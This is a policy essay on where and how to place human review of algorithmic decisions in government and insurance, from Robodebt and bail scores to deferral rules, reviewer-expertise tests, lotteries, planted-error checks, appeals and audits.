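The most practical argument for review is that a model can use only what the record contains. Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in the 1950s, gave a well-known example. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A better formula would hardly help, because broken legs are too rare to be given a weight, and thousands of other rare facts could matter just as much.

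But people also see exceptional circumstances where there are none. The weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city treated a missing telephone number as a warning sign, though it meant little. A reviewer who acts on more false warnings than real ones makes the agency's decisions less accurate.

The argument therefore supports review by someone who can find and verify facts that the model didn't have. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence fits this well, because a manager who corroborates a score by rereading the same data would not learn about the broken leg.

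### Someone to answer to

Another argument for human review applies even if reviewers are no more accurate than the model. People who lose their income or liberty are owed a reason and a chance to give their side, and somebody has to be responsible for the answer. On this view, an agency that correctly refuses a claim still wrongs the claimant if nobody will listen to an objection. Robodebt's designers kept the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, which would have wronged recipients even if every debt had been real.

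In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq disputes how much of this requires a human decision-maker. A claimant can submit evidence when software makes the decision, and an agency can explain that decision, as the CJEU now requires. Human reasons are not always better. The judges in the 1975 bail study listed many considerations but followed the prosecutor's recommendation, so a defendant who relied on their stated reasons would have argued about the wrong things.

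Huq's point is persuasive for evidence and explanations, but less so for responsibility. Someone must be able to acknowledge that a rule should not apply to a particular person, and must be subject to discipline for refusing to consider the question. Software can't fill this role, but the person who does need not be the first to handle the case. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a right to contest a decision before a person with real authority more strongly than it supports requiring a human to approve every decision.

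Few people use a right to contest. In the Cigna plans for older Americans, patients appealed about one refusal in five. A person who has just lost an income may also be the least able to gather documents and meet a deadline. An organisation that depends on appeals to find its errors will therefore miss many of them.

### Whether prediction should decide at all

Some critics think that review comes too late, because the mistake was to base the decision on a prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about the person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare score, a hiring tool and a life insurance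 score. They argue that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can justify how the system avoids seven common flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting higher bail for someone who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.
- The data may measure the wrong thing, as when healthcare costs stand in for medical need.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system scores. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool.
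- Many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. The company that sold the Epic sepsis model claimed an AUC of at least 0.76, and an outside study found 0.63.
- The system may work worse for some groups, and equalising its statistics may leave the underlying inequality in place.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
- People may respond to the score. A proposed rule for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longer after a transplant, which would have given patients a reason not to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get one.

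Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws undermine all three claims and are hard to fix with better engineering. The point about contesting decisions is especially awkward for companies that advertise how few people they employ. The makers of Velogica, a life insurance score, claim that humans assess fewer than 5% of applications.

One reply is that people who decide without a model are also predicting. A judge who sets bail guesses what the defendant will do based on memories of other defendants, which nobody can inspect. Most of the seven flaws apply to that guess too. In New York, judges misjudged the riskiest and the least risky defendants, and nobody would have known this without data. If decision-makers must justify each prediction by default, judges should have to as well.

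Some flaws are also easier to fix than others. If a tool overstates the risk of violent crime in a county, the county can correct the figures by counting outcomes among its own defendants. But it can't correct the kind of information shortage that made even the best Fragile Families models miss the children with unusual grades.

The reply weakens the claim that predictive systems are worse than the alternative, but there is still a case for putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer has the data to test a system and a financial interest in selling it, while the people the system scores have neither the data nor a choice about being scored. The argument also applies only to predictions about the future. Robodebt miscalculated what people had already earned, so it would need a different test.

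### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq looks for a general justification for a right to a human decision in accuracy, participation, the quality of the reasoning and effects on other people, and finds none that works. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This right would be enforceable in court and would address concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination as well as statistical calibration.

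One argument for letting a model decide is that it can be tested. An agency can run the same model on 10,000 old files, count the errors in each group and correct them for everyone at once. It can't do this with 60 officials who may each decide differently from one day to the next. Formulas have also been at least as accurate as people in most comparisons since Meehl's, though their average advantage is modest. For a claimant who wants the right answer, a well-tested model may be the better choice.

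But the proposed right would be hard for one person to use. A refused applicant can point out a factual error in the file, but can't tell from one refusal whether the model is miscalibrated. Checking that requires the outcomes of many other people. The lender has these for the applicants it accepted, but nobody has them for those it refused. Courts would need help from regulators or researchers with access to the data for the right to have much effect.

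Calibration also doesn't show whether a decision about one person is right, which may be what that person most wants to argue. Even if a lender's refused applicants would default as often as its well-calibrated model predicts, some of them would have repaid. One may have a signed job offer that the model had no data on. A right to a well-tested model and a right to present the job offer to someone who can act on it protect against different mistakes. Replacing either right with the other would leave the applicant with less protection.

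### Approving the system before anyone reviews a case

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep discretion to depart from the software's output, and some required that human involvement be "meaningful".

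Green argues that all of these policies rely on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and experiments, including his own, found that people rarely do so reliably. He also argues that the policies do harm by making bad systems acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an inaccurate score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. In *Loomis*, for example, the court could allow a disputed score because it expected judges to weigh it sensibly. Green adds that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the human who made the decision instead of on the people who bought or built the system.

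He proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification. For example, an agency that wanted officials to correct benefit scores would first have to test whether they could do so.

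Requiring a justification would have caught some of the failures described earlier. Officials would have had to explain how income averaging could prove a fortnightly debt from an annual total, a problem lawyers had already raised in 2014. Rotterdam would have had to defend its use of 315 data points, which included caseworkers' remarks about people's appearance.

The proposal relies on institutions that can also fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but an official misled the investigation, and the Ombudsman's report did not settle whether income averaging was lawful. Elected representatives may approve a harsh system because voters like it. Approval happens before the system is in use, so the reviewers would have to review it again once there were live results. Amsterdam's model passed its tests after being corrected for bias, but it was biased again in the pilot.

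Green's evidence about reviewers is also weaker for jobs in which they have information that the score leaves out. His experiments gave people little beyond the facts that the score had already used. The Allegheny hotline staff, who had heard the caller, were less likely to follow scores that a fault had made wrong. Under Green's proposal, an agency that could show such evidence would be free to rely on its staff.

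Approving a rule can't replace reviewing its application to a person whose case is unusual. A legislature could approve a sound rule for caregivers' hours and have no way of knowing that one assessor would record an amputee as having no foot problems. But a reviewer who notices that mistake doesn't help the thousands of people whom a bad rule treats as its designers intended.

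## Where to place human review

Reviewing individual cases catches different mistakes than approving a whole system, so an agency has to decide where in the process to put reviewers, as well as how many to employ.

### Seven places to look

| Where a person can act | Errors to catch there | Errors likely to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to predict at all | A score that can't justify the decision | Faults that appear only in use |
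| Choosing the outcome and threshold | A label that measures the wrong thing, or a threshold that makes wrongful penalties too common | Wrong facts about one person |
| Checking the input data | Missing, outdated or mistyped records | Facts that no record contains |
| Routing uncertain cases to staff | Mistakes in cases where the model is unsure | Mistakes in cases where it is confident |
| Reviewing an adverse decision before it takes effect | Wrongful penalties and refusals | Mistakes in people's favour |
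| Hearing appeals | Mistakes that the person can see and prove | Mistakes against people who don't appeal |
| Auditing results, with the power to stop the system | Patterns across many cases, such as unequal error rates | A single unusual case |

Mistakes are easiest to correct early in the process, because one correction applies to everyone. Before an agency buys a model, someone should ask whether the event it would predict has already happened. If it has, as with last year's earnings, staff can look for evidence of it, and should use a score at most to help decide whom to ask.

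An agency can test its choice of outcome before training a model. Two officials could independently label the same 100 old files. If they disagree about 25 of them, the label depends heavily on who applies it, and a model trained on such labels will partly predict officials' opinions. A small check of the input data can also find serious faults. In Michigan, a clerk who compared 50 imported records with the originals might have found the fault that left MiDAS without information it needed.

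### The deferral rule

Once a system is running, most agencies can't examine every case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) proposes letting an algorithm handle some cases so that people can spend more effort on each of the rest. A deferral rule determines which cases go to people.

Suppose that an agency penalises people for fraud. A wrongful penalty costs 10 units, including the harm to the person, and a missed case costs 2. If p is the risk that someone committed fraud, and the scores are calibrated, the two possible decisions have these expected losses:

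penalise: 10 × (1 − p)

leave alone: 2 × p

Software that picks the smaller loss will penalise only people whose risk is above 10/12, or 83%.

A review costs 0.5 in staff time. Reviewers also make mistakes, which cost 0.6 per case on average. The agency should send a case to a person when the software's expected loss exceeds the cost of review plus the reviewer's expected loss:

the smaller of 2p and 10(1 − p) > 0.5 + 0.6

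Cases go to human review when the risk is between 0.55 and 0.89, because in that range both leaving the person alone and penalising them have an expected loss above 1.1.

| Risk | Software's better choice | Its expected loss | Expected loss with review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Leave alone | 0.60 | 1.10 | Software |
| 0.60 | Leave alone | 1.20 | 1.10 | Reviewer |
| 0.80 | Leave alone | 1.60 | 1.10 | Reviewer |
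| 0.87 | Penalise | 1.30 | 1.10 | Reviewer |
| 0.95 | Penalise | 0.50 | 1.10 | Software |

The software's expected loss peaks at 1.67, when the risk is 83%. If the reviewer's average loss rises from 0.6 to 1.2, the total loss with review is 1.7, so no case is worth reviewing. An agency that doesn't measure how often its reviewers are wrong could therefore be paying for review that makes its decisions worse.

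In this example, most of the review band lies below 83%, where the software would not have penalised the person, so review there mainly catches missed fraud. People with a risk above 89% get a penalty without review, although up to 11% of them at any given score are innocent. The rule minimises total loss but gives no weight to a person's claim to a hearing, and Article 22 might forbid those automatic penalties.

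The result also depends on the costs. If 20 minutes of an official's time costs £10, a unit is worth £20, so a wrongful penalty in the example costs £200. Robodebt's refunds averaged nearly A$2,000 per person. If a wrongful penalty costs 100 units instead of 10, and reviewers penalise 10% of innocent people and clear 25% of fraudsters, review is worthwhile only for fraud risks between about 91% and 99%. Below 91%, the agency should leave people alone, because even with review it would penalise too many innocent people.

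Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule of this kind on predictions of dangerously warm water for salmon in the Columbia River. They proved that, if all errors are equally serious, review improves accuracy only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases the model passes on. In their test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. They also showed that an agency without enough staff to review every worthwhile case should start with those where review saves the most. In the fraud example, these are the cases close to 83%.

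More complex estimates of risk may not help decide which cases need review. Yu and colleagues built a model to predict when a river forecast would be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the forecast's own confidence, but a simple rule based only on that confidence led to lower costs. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar conditions sent every case to review. A benefit agency that moves a model to a new city could also have to choose between reviewing every case and trusting scores that nobody has tested there.

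### Testing whether reviewers know anything extra

A case with a risk of 80% is uncertain, but that alone doesn't make it worth reviewing. Suppose that 100 claimants have identical files and that 80 of them committed fraud. A reviewer who has only those files can't tell which 80. Whatever the reviewer does, the expected loss is at least 1.6 per case, the same as the software's, and the review adds 0.5. To get the loss down to 0.6, the reviewer would need enough information from outside the files to, for example, clear 18 of the 20 honest claimants and catch 60 of the 80 fraudsters.

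An agency can test whether its reviewers know something useful that a risk score leaves out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied doctors' decisions on whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts used by a standard risk score, then checked what would happen if the decisions within each pair were swapped.

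In most pairs the swap made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. It mattered in 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need hospital care and sent the other one home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. Doctors who knew only the nine facts would have been right in about 22 of the 44 pairs. The actual doctors may have learned something by talking to the patients, for example that one was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

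Yet the doctors' decisions were arguably worse than simply following the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 80% of patients, including 98% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. So a reviewer can have useful knowledge and still make worse decisions, and an agency may do better by using the reviewer's judgement as an input to the prediction than by letting the reviewer decide.

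Few people have identical records when the records are detailed. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of people whom none of the available algorithms can tell apart, and test whether experts can. They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung. On average the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (about 30%) where every algorithm predicted a collapse, each radiologist's answers correlated better with the truth than any algorithm's.

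The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, and so was right about 107 patients, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The radiologist's answers are clearly better if a false alarm is much worse than a miss, as in the fraud example, but a hospital should follow the algorithms if a miss is worse.

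*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the patients with gut bleeding. It reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, and a hospital could decide for each group whether to ask the doctor or follow the score. A benefit agency could do something similar if staff recorded their judgement on a random sample of claims before specialists established the facts. The test is harder to use in courts, where the decision affects what the defendant does next.

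Even a good test will miss some cases that need review. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian et al., 2026) shows that if reviewers rely on information the system can't observe, the system can't work out exactly which cases they would judge better. The amputee's form looked ordinary, so a rule based on uncertainty would not have sent it for review. Caseworkers and claimants therefore need a way to ask for a review themselves.

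### When a lottery is better than another reviewer

Sometimes an agency has too few places for everyone who should have one, and neither the score nor a reviewer can show who needs them most. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for a lottery in such cases. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to something even if others have a slightly stronger one. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it. A weighted lottery gives both a chance, with slightly better odds for the first.

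The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if it gave a medicine to a patient who would otherwise only lose a finger, rather than to one who would die without it. Jain and colleagues therefore propose giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots among those near the threshold.

One study tested a partial lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people, with enough places on support programmes for a quarter of them. The places were meant for people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, who made up 44% of the group. When the quarter with the highest predicted risk got the places, about 63% of the places went to people the programmes were meant for. In the partial lottery, half the places went to the people with the highest scores, and the rest were assigned by a weighted draw among the next quarter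 of the whole group. This lowered the share by less than one percentage point, because people near the threshold differed so little.

A lottery also helps when many organisations use similar models. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies use the same supplier of hiring tools, so an applicant whom the supplier's model underrates could be rejected by many of them. Choosing randomly among candidates with similar scores makes that less likely.

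Jain and colleagues oppose using lotteries in court, because defendants aren't competing with each other for a scarce good and each is owed a judgement on the facts. The same reasoning applies to penalties for fraud. A lottery is also a poor choice if a ten-minute phone call would show who needs the place more.

### Keeping reviewers independent and alert

Reviewers can contribute what they know only if they don't simply adopt the machine's answer. One safeguard is to have them record their own judgement before they see it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI system's answers from the start, while others recorded their own first and could revise them after seeing the system's.

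Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than those who saw the answer from the start, but their diagnoses were slightly worse because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Asking reviewers to judge first is therefore most useful when they have information that the system lacks. Otherwise it may mainly preserve their own errors. It also gives an agency the independent judgements it needs to test whether reviewers have such information.

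A more accurate system makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because errors are rarer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Many airports deal with this by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners find out at once whether they have spotted a fake weapon. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must have more training.

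An agency could do the same by planting files with known errors among the real ones. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, and caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. But they often left their own ratings unchanged, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An agency should therefore measure both whether reviewers notice errors and whether they change the decision.

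The evidence on feedback is mixed. In one set of laboratory experiments, described in the study of individual differences, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only adding short periods with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking for fake identity documents, found no support for using feedback to reduce errors when fakes are rare. It also points out that screeners can't get feedback on every real case, because they are needed only when the right answer isn't already known. Planted files avoid that problem, but an agency should watch whether reviewers also start rejecting more correct decisions.

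### How much time review takes

Suppose an agency sends 50,000 cases a year to review and each takes 20 minutes. That is 16,667 hours of work, or about ten full-time employees working 1,700 hours a year each. If reviewers spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors did on claims, one person could finish all 50,000 in about two days. Reviewing another 1,000 files with planted errors, at 20 minutes each, would take a fifth of one employee's year. Each of the ten reviewers would see 100 of these files, enough to estimate each person's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

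Ten reviewers could handle only about 20 more cases a week than arrive on average, so a backlog of 200 would take about ten weeks to clear. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore treats the downside of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the experts' workload. If the agency has stopped someone's payment in the meantime, the delay is itself a penalty, so it would be better to keep paying until someone has reviewed the case.

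The number of cases sent to review can also be hard to predict. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic, using eight different set-ups. All eight were between 68% and 70% accurate. But if a person reviewed every answer with a confidence score below 0.99, the share reviewed would range from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up. An agency with 50,000 cases a year would need one person for a month at the low end and four full-time staff at the high end. Reviewing only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would have missed 191 questions on which all eight gave the same answer but the human coders had given a different one.

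Telling reviewers where to look in a case may save more time than choosing the right cases for them to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. The paper compared a risk score that picks out cases likely to contain errors with an AI system that flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay for part of the benefits.

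| Method | Of 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, number brought below it |
|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

Where both methods worked, the risk score alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination. The flags can't detect income that a household never reported, so they fell short on their own in states such as Massachusetts.

Much of the saving comes from the simulation's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. These figures make a minute spent on a correct flag about three times as productive. The advantage remained under many changes to the figures, but Chohlas-Wood did not test an actual AI system on real files and says it is still unclear whether one would be reliable enough.

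### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Appeals seem to take less staff time than reviewing every adverse decision, largely because staff don't review the cases of people who don't object. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If one in five appeals and about 80% of the appeals succeed, as in the Cigna plans for older Americans, the agency will correct about 160 mistakes and leave about 840 uncorrected.

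An agency can make appealing easier by phoning people who don't answer letters, putting a contact number on the decision and delaying the penalty until someone has heard their side. It should also treat silence as a sign that the letter may not have arrived. In Robodebt, the department instead averaged the income of people who didn't reply.

Some people won't appeal however easy it is, and few people complain about being paid too much. To find out how many unappealed refusals are wrong, an agency has to check some of them. If it checks a random sample of 200 out of 4,000 and finds 30 mistakes, it can estimate that about 600 are wrong, with a likely range of about 400 to 800. Checking 200 refusals at 20 minutes each would take one person about two weeks.

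Successful appeals can also point to a rule that is wrong for everyone, as the rulings against income averaging did. When an appeal reveals a fault, staff should therefore have to search for other people it affected.

### Audits that can stop the system

Approving decisions one by one is a poor way to supervise a system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that approving every output without real judgement is not oversight, and that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. Under the deferral rule, reviewers don't see the cases that the software decides alone, but an auditor can examine them.

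In the fraud example, the software penalises people without review only if their risk is above 89%, so fewer than 11% of those penalties should be wrongful. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of them and finds that 40, or 20%, were wrongful. That is too many to blame on chance, so the scores must be too high. Automatic penalties then have an average loss of 2, compared with 1.1 for a review. The agency should stop them until it has corrected the scores. The auditor should also check a random sample of the people the software left alone, since errors there would not show up among the penalties.

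The agency should decide in advance how many errors would make it stop using the system, because managers who choose the limit after seeing the results can choose one that the system meets. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they expect testing and oversight but leave organisations important choices about what to measure and what result is acceptable.

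Auditors also need access to the original files and enough independence to report what they find, since a senior official misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. Stopping a system doesn't help the people it has already penalised, so someone has to review the old cases, as Michigan did.
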